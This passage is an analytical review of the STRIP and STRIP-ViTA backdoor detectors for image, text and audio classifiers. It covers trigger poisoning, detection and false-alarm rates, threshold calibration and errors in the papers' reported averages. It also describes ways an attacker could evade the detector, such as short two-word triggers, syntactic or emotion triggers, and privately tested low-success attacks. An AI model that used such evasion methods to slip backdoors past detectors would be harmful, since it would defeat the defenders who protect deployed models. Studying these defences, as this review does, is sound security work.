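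Gao and colleagues conclude from these results that STRIP works better on deeper networks. They suggest that a network with more parameters memorises the trigger more firmly, which keeps triggered scores low, and learns the clean classes more precisely, so disturbing a clean image changes its prediction more. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments can't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper networks were also more accurate on clean images and their triggers worked more reliably. A trigger that fails on 1% of ordinary images probably fails on more of the blends, which would raise the FAR regardless of depth.

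The STRIP-ViTA preprint, which extends the method to text and audio, includes another comparison of this kind. It uses ResNet20 and ResNet44, which have 20 and 44 layers and shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. Gao and colleagues trained each network separately on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, stamping a patch from an earlier attack on 600 training images each time. All four backdoors had an attack success rate of 100% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than half a percentage point.

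STRIP missed none of the triggered images on any of the four models, and the preprint describes the method as insensitive to model complexity. This seems to conflict with the earlier conclusion that depth helps. Both could be true if depth stops helping once a network is deep enough to learn the trigger perfectly. But STRIP already had zero misses on ResNet20, so it could not do better on ResNet44, and these experiments can't show whether depth still makes a difference.

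### Overlays from an unrelated dataset

In the original experiments, the overlays came from the dataset the model was trained on. For the ResNet tests, Gao and colleagues instead overlaid CIFAR10 pictures with traffic signs, and vice versa. They reasoned that an overlay only has to disturb the input strongly, so its subject should hardly matter.

This was risky because a model trained on animals and vehicles has no class for a speed-limit sign, so a traffic sign on top of a frog isn't evidence for a competing class as a picture of a horse would be. The model might have kept classifying the image as a frog, giving a low entropy score. This did not happen often enough to spoil detection. For the ResNet20 model trained on CIFAR10, the threshold at an FRR of 1% was 0.25 bits, not far from the 0.28 and 0.38 bits of the earlier experiments, though the networks and triggers differ too much for a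 strict comparison.

The thresholds for the traffic-sign models were lower, at 0.083 bits with ResNet20 and 0.034 bits with ResNet44, again at an FRR of 1%. The 43 traffic-sign classes allow a higher maximum entropy than CIFAR10's ten, but the clean images with the lowest entropy were closer to zero than those in CIFAR10. The triggered images had even lower entropy, so the FAR remained at zero.

Unrelated overlays make STRIP easier to use because a defender can collect them from anywhere. But the defender still needs a held-out set of clean images, similar to those the model will receive, to set the threshold.

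### A backdoored model from another team

Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP on a backdoored traffic-sign classifier that Wang and colleagues had released with their work on Neural Cleanse. The classifier is a LeNet, an early and simple type of convolutional network. Its trigger is a white two-by-two-pixel square in the bottom-right corner, which covers 0.4% of the image. The model classified 96.51% of clean images correctly, and the trigger worked on 97.44% of the images that carried it.

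STRIP did noticeably worse here, with an FAR of 7.30% at an FRR of 3% and 5.95% at an FRR of 5%. On the traffic-sign models that the team trained itself, STRIP missed no triggered inputs even at an FRR of 1% or less.

Gao and his co-authors attribute the difference to the trigger's success rate, which they call quite low for a method that relies on the attack being strong. They add that an attacker has little reason to use a weak trigger, because one who accepts a lower success rate could use a universal adversarial patch, a pattern that fools an ordinary model on most images, without tampering with the training.

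The trigger failed to fool the model on 2.56% of images. Even if STRIP let through all of these harmless images, they would make up only part of the 7.30% of triggered images that it missed. At least 4.74% of triggered images, or about one in 21, got past the detector and fooled the model. An attacker who can try repeatedly would not need many attempts to succeed, although most of them would raise an alarm.

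It is also unclear whether 97.44% counts as a weak attack. An attacker might well be satisfied with it, and might not even notice the difference from 100%. The LeNet also differs from the team's own models in architecture, trigger and training, and any of these could have contributed. For instance, its trigger is only four pixels, so a bright overlay has to cover very little of the image to change the whole trigger.

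The abstract of the preprint nevertheless claims that STRIP-ViTA "can always achieve" an FRR and FAR of 0% on images. The LeNet did not achieve this. The four ResNets all reached an FAR of 0%, but the lowest FRR in the results for ResNet44 on GTSRB is 0.5%, so the comparison with other defences gives an average FRR of 0.125% for images. In the 2022 journal version, Gao, Kim and colleagues added the condition "given strong attack success rate", which they say attackers always prefer.

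### The choice of attacks

Gao and colleagues released their code for images, so other researchers can check these results. The publisher's record of the conference paper also has a badge showing that reviewers evaluated the artifacts and found them reusable. Releasing and reviewing code helps catch programming errors, but it can't correct for a narrow selection of attacks.

The experiments mostly tested STRIP on backdoors that suited it, because a trigger that never fails on ordinary images is also the kind most likely to survive blending. For the STRIP-ViTA experiments, the team made sure that its attacks nearly always succeeded, typically more than 95% of the time, on the grounds that a backdoor's whole strength is its reliability. This is a reasonable description of what attackers want. The one outside model had only a slightly lower attack success rate, and STRIP's misses rose from none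 to 7.30%.

The authors took most of their trigger patterns from published attacks rather than inventing ones to make STRIP look good. However, they trained nearly all the backdoored models themselves. Their attacker tried to avoid STRIP only in separate tests with source-specific triggers and with a model trained to hide the entropy gap.

Two thousand images with the same trigger on the same model give a precise miss rate for that model, but they count as only one case for estimating what share of backdoors STRIP can detect. The four ResNets provide four cases. Even if they were a random sample of the backdoors that attackers build, four successes out of four would be compatible, at the 95% level, with STRIP failing on up to 53% of such backdoors, because 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05.

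The experiments also leave out large images. Many classifiers in use take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, about 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR10 image, and sort them into hundreds or thousands of classes. Gao and his co-authors didn't test STRIP on such classifiers, so their results don't show whether blends of large, detailed photographs leave a model as uncertain as blends of small ones do. The position of the trigger may matter as well. *MISA* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, reports backdoored traffic-sign models in which triggers placed in the main part of the image led to higher entropy than clean images had, whereas STRIP relies on triggered images having lower entropy.

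## The extension to text and audio

Laying one picture over another leaves parts of both visible, but words can't be combined this way. A text classifier looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary, and the sum of "dreadful" and "loan" is not in it. Averaging the numbers that represent the two words inside the model would require access to its internals, which STRIP's defender doesn't have. For STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues therefore kept the entropy score and changed the perturbation. For text, the defender replaces most of the words in the input with words from the overlay. For audio, the defender adds a second recording to the first.

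### Replacing words

To make one blend from a text, the defender's system does the following:

1. Draw a text at random from the held-out clean set. This is the overlay.
2. Rank the words of the overlay by their TF-IDF score.
3. Take the m words with the highest scores.
4. Choose m positions at random in a copy of the input, and put the m words there.

Gao and colleagues set m to 70% of the input's length. One of their models has a 100-word input, so each blend keeps 30 words of the input and takes 70 from the overlay.

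TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a text. In its usual form, the score of word w in text d is

TF-IDF(w, d) = f(w, d) · log(D / D_w)

where f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, D is the number of texts in the collection, and D_w is the number of texts that contain w. The word "the" occurs in practically every review, so D / D_w is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. If "dreadful" occurs twice in a review and in only one of every 100 reviews overall, its score is 2 · log 100, or 9.2 with the natural logarithm. Words with high scores disturb the input more, because a classifier learns little from "the" and a lot from "dreadful". The ranking can't be very selective, though. If the overlay is also 100 words long, taking the top 70 does little more than leave out the 30 most ordinary words.

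Replacing words, unlike inserting them, also keeps the remaining words in their original positions. This matters because Gao and colleagues trained their models on trigger words at fixed positions.

### How often replacement deletes the trigger

Overlaying another image usually weakens an image trigger without removing it, whereas replacing words in a text either keeps or deletes each trigger word. If the trigger is a single word and each blend replaces 70% of the words, an average of 70 in 100 blends contain no trigger. The model's predictions on those blends have about the same entropy as its predictions on blends of a clean text.

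Suppose the model's average entropy is 1.5 bits on blends without the trigger and 0 on blends with it. An input with a one-word trigger then scores about 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05 bits. A typical clean text scores higher, but the threshold has to be below the scores of nearly all clean texts, and many of those will be less than 1.05 bits.

With several trigger words, the chance of losing all of them falls quickly. For k words it is roughly 0.7ᵏ. The exact value is slightly lower, because the system replaces a fixed number of words and each deleted trigger word uses up one replacement. For seven trigger words in a text of 100, it is

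(70/100) · (69/99) · (68/98) · … · (64/94) ≈ 0.075

so about 92 of 100 blends keep at least one trigger word. For ten trigger words in a text of 150, the chance of losing all of them is 2.5%.

But one surviving trigger word may not be enough, because the attacker trains the model on the full set. If the backdoor needs at least two of its words, 32% of blends lack a working trigger in the seven-word case and 14% in the ten-word case.

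Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *RAP*, which proposes a rival detector for text. They argue that STRIP's designers assumed an attacker who inserts several words, while a stealthy attacker would insert just one. The defender could replace fewer words, but then clean texts would change less and the model would stay confident on them too. In tests with one trigger word or sentence per text, the best share of words to replace ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and attack. Yang and colleagues found these values by trying many and keeping the best for each attack, which a defender can't do without triggered inputs. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a comparison of text defences, replaced only 5% of the words in most of its tests.

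The method also assumes that the trigger consists of words. Replacing most of a sentence's words destroys its grammar, and *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) found that STRIP caught at most half of the triggered inputs when the trigger was a sentence structure.

### The tasks and the planted backdoors

Gao and colleagues tested the method on two text datasets, IMDB and Consumer Complaint, and one audio dataset, Speech Commands. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, half of them for training, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. Consumer Complaint contains complaints about financial products. The researchers merged some of its 18 categories and dropped others, leaving ten classes and about 100,000 training texts. Speech Commands contains one-second recordings of single English words, from which they took the ten digits "zero"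 to "nine".

For both text tasks, they used a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word in both directions, carrying information along as it goes. For the complaints, they also trained a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN), which scans a sequence for short patterns as an image network scans a picture. For speech, they used a 1D CNN on the sound wave and a 2D CNN on a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

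The IMDB trigger consisted of seven words, among them "jerky", "radiant" and "tents", each inserted at its own fixed position. The Consumer Complaint trigger had ten words, including deliberate misspellings such as "comoany", to show that an attacker can choose any words. Each trigger made up about 7% of its text. The audio trigger was a burst of random noise that sounds like background noise.

| Task and model | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy of an honest model |
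|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 7 words | 100% | 85.02% | 84.72% |
| Consumer Complaint, LSTM | 10 words | 99.54% | 78.78% | 78.90% |
| Consumer Complaint, 1D CNN | 10 words | 99.94% | 79.53% | 79.57% |
| Speech Commands, 1D CNN | Noise | 98.36% | 86.63% | 86.43% |
| Speech Commands, 2D CNN | Noise | 99.43% | 96.58% | 96.77% |

For text, the attacker needed to poison only 600 of the 25,000 training reviews and 3,000 of the complaints. For speech, the authors poisoned 1,000 recordings, almost 9% of the 11,360 they list as training data.

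### Results on text

The table gives the FAR, the share of triggered texts missed, at four settings of the FRR. Each input had 100 blends. IMDB has two sets of results because the authors changed how they chose the overlays.

| FRR | IMDB, overlays from both classes | IMDB, overlays from the opposite class | Consumer Complaint, LSTM | Consumer Complaint, 1D CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.50% | 0.65% | 1.30% | 0.05% |
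| 3% | 10.3% | 2.05% | 3.50% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 24.0% | 7.10% | 19.6% | 6.10% |
| 0.5% | 32.6% | 19.9% | 36.9% | 13.1% |

STRIP-ViTA clearly detects these triggers, but its results are much worse than those on the team's own image models. At an FRR of 1%, the highest FAR among the main image triggers was 1.85%, for the small square on MNIST, while the lowest FAR on text was 6.10%.

The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks is also steeper. For the Consumer Complaint LSTM, lowering the FRR from 3% to 0.5% would raise the share of missed attacks from 3.5% to 36.9%. The threshold would fall from 0.594 to 0.336 bits, so about a third of the triggered complaints score between those two values. In the CIFAR10 experiment with a small trigger, by contrast, no triggered image scored above a hundred-millionth of a bit.

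Blends that lose all ten trigger words can't explain such high scores. They should make up only 2.5% of blends, and even if each had the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits, they would add just 0.08 bits to the average. The model's predictions must often have been uncertain even when some of the trigger words remained. A partial trigger evidently works less reliably than the full ten words, which have an attack success rate of 99.54%.

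On the same complaints and at an FRR of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed three of 2,000 triggered texts with the 1D CNN (an FAR of 0.15%) and 70 with the LSTM (3.5%). Gao and colleagues note that choosing a 1D CNN could make detection easier, but they also describe STRIP-ViTA as insensitive to the model's architecture. It works on both, but with one backdoored model of each kind, it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the architecture and how much to chance differences in training.

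Gao and colleagues then planted ten triggers in one Consumer Complaint LSTM, each with its own target class. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for every trigger, but at an FRR of 0.5% or 1%, it was very high for some. They attributed this to a few clean complaints with extremely low entropy, which lowered the threshold. Because such complaints are rare, they suggest setting the threshold with more clean samples. That may not solve the problem, because with 2,000 clean texts and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is roughly the 20th lowest entropy, so one or two odd complaints can't move it far. A larger sample would help only if the original sample happened to contain too many low-entropy complaints.

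In another test, all ten triggers led to the same class, and the FAR stayed below 2% at an FRR of 3%. However, both backdoored models classified only about 64% of clean complaints correctly, compared with 78.9% for a model without a backdoor, so a user who checks accuracy would probably reject them. With 3,000 poisoned texts for each of the ten triggers, as much as 30% of the training data may have had the attacker's labels. The authors acknowledge that an attacker would have to tune such an attack more carefully.

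### Why two classes need overlays from the opposite class

When the IMDB overlays came from both classes, the FAR at an FRR of 3% was 10.3%. Drawing them only from the class opposite to the model's prediction for the unperturbed review cut the FAR to 2.05%. For example, if the model classifies a review as negative, the system takes all the overlays from positive reviews.

When overlays are drawn from both classes, about half of them share the input's class. A favourable review blended with 70 words from another favourable review is still favourable, so the model stays confident even without a trigger. With ten equally common classes, this affects only a tenth of the blends. If the entropy is 0 when the classes match and 0.6 bits when they differ, the average is 0.54 bits with ten classes but 0.3 bits with two. Using overlays only from the opposite class raises the two-class average to 0.6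 bits.

The measured thresholds fit this explanation. At an FRR of 3%, the threshold rose from 0.18 to 0.29 bits when the overlays came from the opposite class. Clean reviews had higher entropy, which left a wider range below the threshold in which triggered reviews could be detected.

The change may also lower the entropy scores of triggered reviews. Suppose a negative review contains a trigger that makes the model classify it as positive. Its overlays now come from negative reviews, so a blend that has lost the trigger combines negative words from both reviews, and the model can confidently predict "negative". The prediction has changed, but H measures only confidence, so the score stays low and the system still flags the review. A positive overlay would have produced a mixed text and a higher entropy. Gao and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so it is unclear how much this one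 contributed.

The defender has to know the class of each overlay, which the original method did not require. The model's own predictions on the held-out texts could probably serve as labels, since a backdoored model is accurate on clean inputs. In tasks with more than two classes, the defender would similarly leave out overlays from the predicted class. This should help less, because fewer of the overlays belong to that class.

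Even with these overlays, IMDB remains difficult. The entropy of a two-class output can't exceed 1 bit, and replacing 70% of a positive review with words from a negative one may turn it into a negative review. The model would then predict the new class confidently, giving the clean review a low entropy score. At an FRR of 0.5%, STRIP-ViTA missed 19.9% of the triggered reviews.

### Adding one recording to another

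Audio is easier to perturb than text because recordings, like images, consist of numbers that can be added. The system adds a random clip from the held-out set to the incoming clip, sample by sample. A blend of two clean clips sounds like two people saying different digits at once. If the incoming clip contains the noise trigger, the noise remains in every blend, along with the added voice.

At an FRR of 3%, the entropy thresholds were only 0.066 bits for the 1D CNN and 0.036 bits for the 2D CNN, out of a possible 3.32. Some clean clips therefore produced near-certain predictions on nearly every blend, perhaps because one voice was much louder than the other. As with the handwritten digits, STRIP can catch a triggered input only if its entropy is very close to zero.

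Gao and colleagues report the audio FAR in two ways. The first counts every triggered clip that scored above the threshold. The second leaves out those that no longer made the model output the target class.

| FRR | 1D CNN, all misses | 1D CNN, working attacks only | 2D CNN, all misses | 2D CNN, working attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% | 5.45% | 5.45% |
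| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% | 7.80% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% | 9.35% | 9.25% |

The audio models' miss rates change much less with the FRR than the text models' rates. At an FRR of 0.5%, the audio models miss fewer than 10% of triggered inputs, while the text models miss between 13% and 37%. But at an FRR of 3% or more, all three text models miss a smaller share than either audio model, provided the IMDB overlays come from the opposite class.

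The method also worked on a model with two noise triggers, one in the first half-second with the target "zero" and the other in the second half with the target "one". At an FRR of 3%, the FARs were 3.65% and 2.45%.

STRIP-ViTA is well suited to detecting a steady noise used as a trigger, because the noise keeps the same frequencies when any second voice is blended in. *EmoBack* (2024) instead used the speaker's emotion as the trigger in a speaker-identification system, and STRIP-ViTA missed many triggered clips even when set to reject 25% or 50% of clean clips.

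### Whether to count triggers that have stopped working

The authors leave out some missed clips because, as they argued for images, a trigger that no longer works does no harm. They say that "many" of the missed clips had such triggers. At an FRR of 3%, STRIP missed 106 of 2,000 clips for the 1D CNN. Of these, 35 had ineffective triggers and the other 71, or two-thirds, were successful attacks. For the 2D CNN, all 109 missed clips were successful attacks.

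At an attack success rate of 98.36%, the trigger should fail on about 33 of 2,000 clips, which is close to the 35 ineffective clips. The number left out stays between 33 and 36 at every setting. So almost every clip whose trigger failed seems to have got past the detector, which makes sense because a clip with an ineffective trigger behaves like a clean one.

Leaving these clips out is reasonable if the aim is to measure harm, although some of them lost their correct label, so their triggers still caused an error. The reported 3.55% excludes the ineffective clips from the misses but still counts them in the total of 2,000. It is therefore the chance that a single attempt both works and escapes detection. The detector misses 71 of roughly 1,967 working attacks, or 3.6%.

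The two figures are almost the same for a strong trigger but can differ widely for a weak one, as another experiment shows. The authors planted two noise triggers that both led to "zero". For the second trigger, the FAR without ineffective clips was almost constant at all four settings. With those clips included, it was 17.65% at an FRR of 0.5% and 6.95% at 5%. They explain that only five of the 2,000 triggered clips "preserve their Trojan effects", and that these five always had high entropy.

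Taken literally, this means that the trigger worked on five of the 2,000 clips and the detector missed all five. The authors' way of counting would give an FAR of 0.25%, even though the detector caught no working attacks. They may instead have meant that the trigger still worked on five of the missed clips. In that case the detector did well, but the trigger must have failed on at least 348 clips, because 353 got past the detector at the strictest setting. The attack success rate would then be at most 82.6%, well below the 95% that the authors say they ensured in their main tests. On either reading, this trigger is too weak to support a claim about detecting strong attacks.

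Yang and colleagues count only triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, so the FAR can't look low just because the attack rarely works.

### The averages in the abstract

The abstract of the STRIP-ViTA preprint gives an average FAR of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio, both at an FRR of 3%. Neither figure is the average of the detailed results.

For text, the three results at that setting are 2.05% for IMDB with overlays from the opposite class, 3.5% for the Consumer Complaint LSTM and 0.15% for the 1D CNN. Their mean is 1.9%. The mean of 2.05% and 0.15% is exactly 1.1%, so Gao and colleagues probably left the LSTM, which had the highest FAR, out of their average. This may well have been an oversight, since they report the 3.5% in the text.

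For audio, after excluding ineffective clips, the false acceptance rate (FAR) is 3.55% for the 1D CNN and 5.45% for the 2D CNN, a mean of 4.5%. The mean is 5.4% if every missed clip counts, including the ineffective ones.

Gao and colleagues also use 1.1% and 3.55% when they compare STRIP-ViTA with other defences. In the abstract of the journal version, which appeared in July 2022, they raised the number of backdoored models from 28 to "more than 30" but repeated both averages.

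The corrected figures are still low enough to support the claim that the method works on text and audio. The choice of FRR matters more than the corrections. At an FRR of 1% instead of 3%, the mean FAR for the same three text models is 10.9%.

### Strong attacks and long triggers

Gao and colleagues sum up the principle behind STRIP as "stronger the attack, easier to be detected". To test it on text, they trained 15 versions of the Consumer Complaint LSTM, with triggers of one to 15 words at random positions. The table gives the attack success rate for six of them and the calculated chance that replacing 105 of the 150 words deletes the whole trigger.

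| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | Chance that a blend loses every trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.86% | 70% |
| 2 | 98.09% | 49% |
| 3 | 97.44% | 34% |
| 5 | 97.91% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.94% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.3% |

The authors found that detection improved as the trigger got longer, and they attribute this to the trigger's higher success rate. But a longer trigger is also more likely to leave some of its words in each blend. The success rate jumps by 28 percentage points between one word and two, and after that it has little room to rise. The chance that some trigger words remain in the blend keeps increasing, so it probably accounts for much of the later gain in detection.

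This makes short triggers of more than one word a problem for the authors' conclusion that the FAR is always low, at an FRR of around 5%, as long as the attacker aims for a high success rate. A two-word trigger has a success rate of 98%, but about half of its blends contain no trigger. An attacker trying to avoid STRIP-ViTA could therefore shorten the trigger from ten words to two and lose less than two percentage points in success rate.

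The audio results are less clear. Noise triggers of 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds had success rates of 96.45%, 95.27%, 95.91% and 98.36%. The authors had expected longer triggers to be stronger, but the 300-millisecond trigger succeeded more often than the 500- and 700-millisecond ones. FARs were lower overall for the 300- and 1,000-millisecond triggers, which had the highest success rates. This fits the principle better than the text results do, because adding a second recording doesn't delete the trigger. But the success rates span only about three percentage points, there is only one model for each length, and the triggers differ in position as well as length. The 300-millisecond trigger began 100 milliseconds into the clip, while the 500- and 700-millisecond ones ran to its end.

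Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker who evades the detector by lowering the success rate gives up the main advantage of a backdoor. That holds if the attacker has to send triggered inputs without testing them first, but *Low-ASR Backdoors* describes an attacker who keeps a copy of the model, tests triggered inputs on it privately and submits only those that work.

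## Threshold, number of blends and running time

Before using STRIP, a defender has to choose the threshold and N, the number of blends per input. The defender needs only clean samples to choose both.

### Two rules for the threshold

In the 2019 paper, Gao and colleagues fit a normal curve to the clean scores. The defender scores the held-out clean images, computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores, and picks a false rejection rate (FRR). The threshold is the point on the curve with that share of the scores below it:

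threshold = μ − z · σ

The value of z comes from the standard normal distribution. It is 2.054 for an FRR of 2%, 2.326 for 1% and 2.576 for 0.5%. For the small square on MNIST, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074. At an FRR of 1%, the threshold is 0.196 − 2.326 × 0.074, or 0.024 bits, while the published value is 0.026. Rounding of the mean and standard deviation can just account for the difference. The formula also comes close to the other published thresholds for an FRR of 1%:

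| Dataset and trigger | Mean | Standard deviation | Calculated threshold | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

(One published threshold doesn't fit. For the heart at an FRR of 2%, the formula gives 0.043 bits, but the paper has 0.055, which is the value for 3%. The slip is harmless, since STRIP missed no hearts even at the lower threshold for 1%.)

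The rule fails at very low FRRs. For an FRR of 0.05%, z is 3.291, and the threshold for the MNIST square would be −0.048 bits. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing and miss every attack. Gao and colleagues note the negative value and omit that setting. For this model, the threshold reaches zero at an FRR of about 0.4%, because the fitted curve puts 0.4% of clean digits below 0 bits.

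For STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues set the threshold directly from the clean scores instead of from a fitted curve. The defender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one whose rank matches the chosen FRR. With 2,000 clean scores and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest score, so STRIP would reject exactly 20 of those inputs. This threshold can't be negative, whatever the shape of the distribution.

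The choice of rule matters more when the clean scores are close to zero. For the LSTM trained on consumer complaints, the published thresholds at FRRs of 5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5% lie within 0.01 bits of one normal curve, with a mean of about 1.31 bits and a standard deviation of 0.38, so either rule would have worked. The 2D speech network's scores are crowded close to zero. A normal curve through its 5% and 1% thresholds would put the 0.5% threshold at 0.008 bits, but the sorted scores put it at 0.014. With the lower threshold, the defender would get fewer false alarms than planned but miss more attacks.

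The rules also react differently to a few unusually low clean scores, like those that raised the false acceptance rate (FAR) in the complaints model with ten triggers. Suppose clean scores follow the curve just described, except that ten of the 2,000 texts score 0 bits. At an FRR of 0.5%, the rank rule takes the tenth-lowest score, so the threshold is 0 and nearly every attack gets through. The normal rule's threshold drops only from 0.33 to 0.30 bits, but the actual FRR is then about 0.9% instead of 0.5%, because STRIP flags the ten odd texts as well as some ordinary ones. A defender who uses the rank rule can get much the same result by accepting an FRR of 1%.

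### Sampling error

A threshold for an FRR of 0.5% depends on the ten lowest of 2,000 scores, and another 2,000 clean inputs would give a somewhat different value. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true FRR of a threshold at rank k out of n follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which is practically the chosen rate. The spread can be considerable, though:

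| Clean scores | Chosen FRR | Rank | 95% range of the true FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 20th | 0.61% to 1.48% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 10th | 0.24% to 0.85% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 100 | 1% | 1st | 0.03% to 3.6% |

The relative error in the false rejection rate (FRR) is roughly 1/√k, where k is the threshold's rank among the clean samples' scores, counting from the lowest. A 10% error requires k = 100, which takes 10,000 clean samples for an FRR of 1% and 20,000 for 0.5%. With 100 samples, the threshold is the lowest score, and the defender has little idea what the FRR will be.

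The normal rule has a smaller sampling error than the rank rule because it uses all the scores. With 2,000 samples and an FRR of 1%, the standard error of the true rate is about 0.11 percentage points, half that of the rank rule. This advantage holds only if the clean scores are close to normal. The fit matters most in the far left tail, where the defender has the fewest scores to check it.

In STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 2,000 clean inputs on which they report the FRR. They therefore set the FRR to values such as 1% rather than measuring it on fresh inputs. This makes their FARs less certain too, especially where a small change in the threshold changes the FAR a lot. For the complaints LSTM, the FAR nearly doubles when the FRR goes from 1% to 0.5%, and a threshold chosen to give an FRR of 1% could easily have a true FRR closer to 0.6%.

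Some evidence suggests that the setting carries over to new data of the same kind. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran STRIP on agents that operate a computer screen and measured an FRR of 1.1%, close to the 1% target. Their own detector's calibration, also a rank rule, guarantees the chosen rate on average, but only for inputs exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that the two could be swapped without changing the statistics.

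### Why each model needs its own threshold

The clean scores depend on how confident the model is on blends, which varies from model to model. At an FRR of 1%, the thresholds in STRIP-ViTA range from 0.018 bits for the 2D speech network to 0.43 bits for the complaints LSTM.

Different tasks account for part of that range, but the threshold also varies between models for the same task. On GTSRB, it was more than twice as high with ResNet20 as with ResNet44. If a defender used the ResNet20 threshold of 0.083 bits on ResNet44, STRIP would reject more than 5% of clean traffic signs, because a threshold of 0.067 bits already gives an FRR of 5% on that network. Using the ResNet44 threshold on ResNet20 would lower the FRR to below 0.5%.

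Models with the same architecture and training dataset can still need different thresholds. For their transparency tests, Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR10 models that differed only in the transparency of the trigger. The thresholds for an FRR of 0.5% ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 bits. Part of this variation is sampling error, and the rest probably comes from the triggers and from chance differences in training.

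Gao and colleagues present the separate threshold for each model as an advantage over Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse uses one boundary for all models, and the defender has to train reference models with and without backdoors to find it. STRIP needs only the deployed model and clean samples.

Setting the threshold also takes little time. Scoring 2,000 images with 100 blends each requires 200,000 predictions, which take about two minutes at the 0.6 milliseconds per blend that Gao and colleagues measured for traffic signs. The defender has to set the threshold again whenever the model changes, for example after further training, or when the blending weights, the overlays or N change.

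### Contaminated samples and drift

Gao and colleagues did not test what happens when the held-out samples contain triggers or no longer resemble the inputs the model receives.

A few triggered samples in the supposedly clean held-out set can make the threshold too low. Let q be the chosen FRR and c the share of held-out samples that carry the trigger, and suppose these have the lowest scores. If c is larger than q, the rank rule puts the threshold among the triggered scores, and STRIP misses a share 1 − q/c of the attacks. With q at 1% and c at 5%, it misses 80% of them. If c is smaller than q, the threshold stays among the clean scores but is still too low. For example, if c is 0.5%, a defender who wants an FRR of 1% gets about 0.5%, and the FAR rises.

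The normal rule is more robust to contamination if the triggered scores are far below the clean ones. In the CIFAR10 experiment with the small trigger, triggered images scored almost 0. Adding 2% of them to the clean set would lower the mean and widen the curve, so the threshold would fall from 0.27 to 0.19 bits. That is still far above every triggered score, so STRIP would miss none of the attacks. A defender who isn't sure the clean set is uncontaminated therefore has a reason to prefer the normal rule, or at least to compare the two thresholds. A large difference between them would suggest that the lowest scores are unusual.

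Drift is a change in the ordinary inputs after the defender has set the threshold. Suppose the clean scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set for an FRR of 1%. If all clean scores fall by half a standard deviation, the FRR rises to 3.4%, and if they fall by a full standard deviation, it rises to 9.2%. If they rise by half a standard deviation, the FRR drops to 0.2%. But whatever raised the clean scores, such as poorer lighting, may also have raised the triggered ones, in which case more triggered inputs will be above the threshold and go undetected.

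A defender can watch for drift by counting alarms. With an FRR of 1%, about 100 in 10,000 clean inputs should set off an alarm, give or take 20. More than that could mean drift or an attack. The predicted classes may help to tell them apart, because nearly all the alarms from an attack with a single target class have the same prediction. The defender can respond to drift by setting a new threshold from recent inputs, but these may include triggered ones, which would contaminate the data used to set it.

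Direct evidence on either problem is hard to find. The closest is *RPP* (2026), which tests detectors on datasets where some classes are much more common than others. In one of its ten comparisons, STRIP's detection score was 98.5% with balanced classes, 63.4% at an imbalance of 10 and 18.6% at an imbalance of 200. STRIP scored lower at 200 than with balanced classes in nine of the comparisons, and in the other it caught nothing even with balanced classes. This shows that STRIP's performance can depend heavily on the make-up of the data. But the imbalance was present in the dataset from the start, so these results are only weak evidence about a threshold that was right when the defender set it and later went out of date.

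### How many blends are enough

A small N makes the test faster but the scores noisier. If the defender draws the overlays independently, the variance of the clean scores has two parts:

variance of H = B² + W²/N

B is the standard deviation of the scores (average entropies) that clean inputs would get with an unlimited number of blends. W is the typical spread in entropy between blends of the same input. More blends reduce W's contribution but not B's, so the standard deviation of the scores falls quickly at first and then levels off.

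Gao and colleagues base their rule for choosing N on this curve, although they don't give the formula. The defender raises N step by step, computes the standard deviation of the clean scores each time, and stops when the standard deviation hardly changes. The rule has no numerical cut-off for this change. It led to 10 blends for the traffic signs. For STRIP-ViTA, they chose 20 blends for both text datasets and 10 for speech.

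In an example with invented values, the mean clean score is 0.9 bits, B is 0.2, W is 0.4, and the threshold comes from the normal rule with an FRR of 1%.

| N | Standard deviation of clean scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Going from 2 to 10 blends nearly quadruples the threshold, so triggered inputs can have much higher entropy and still be detected. Going from 10 to 100 raises the threshold by only about another fifth but takes ten times the computation. The defender has to use the same N to set the threshold and to test inputs. If the defender set the threshold with 100 blends but tested each input with only 10, the FRR in this example would be 2.2% instead of 1%.

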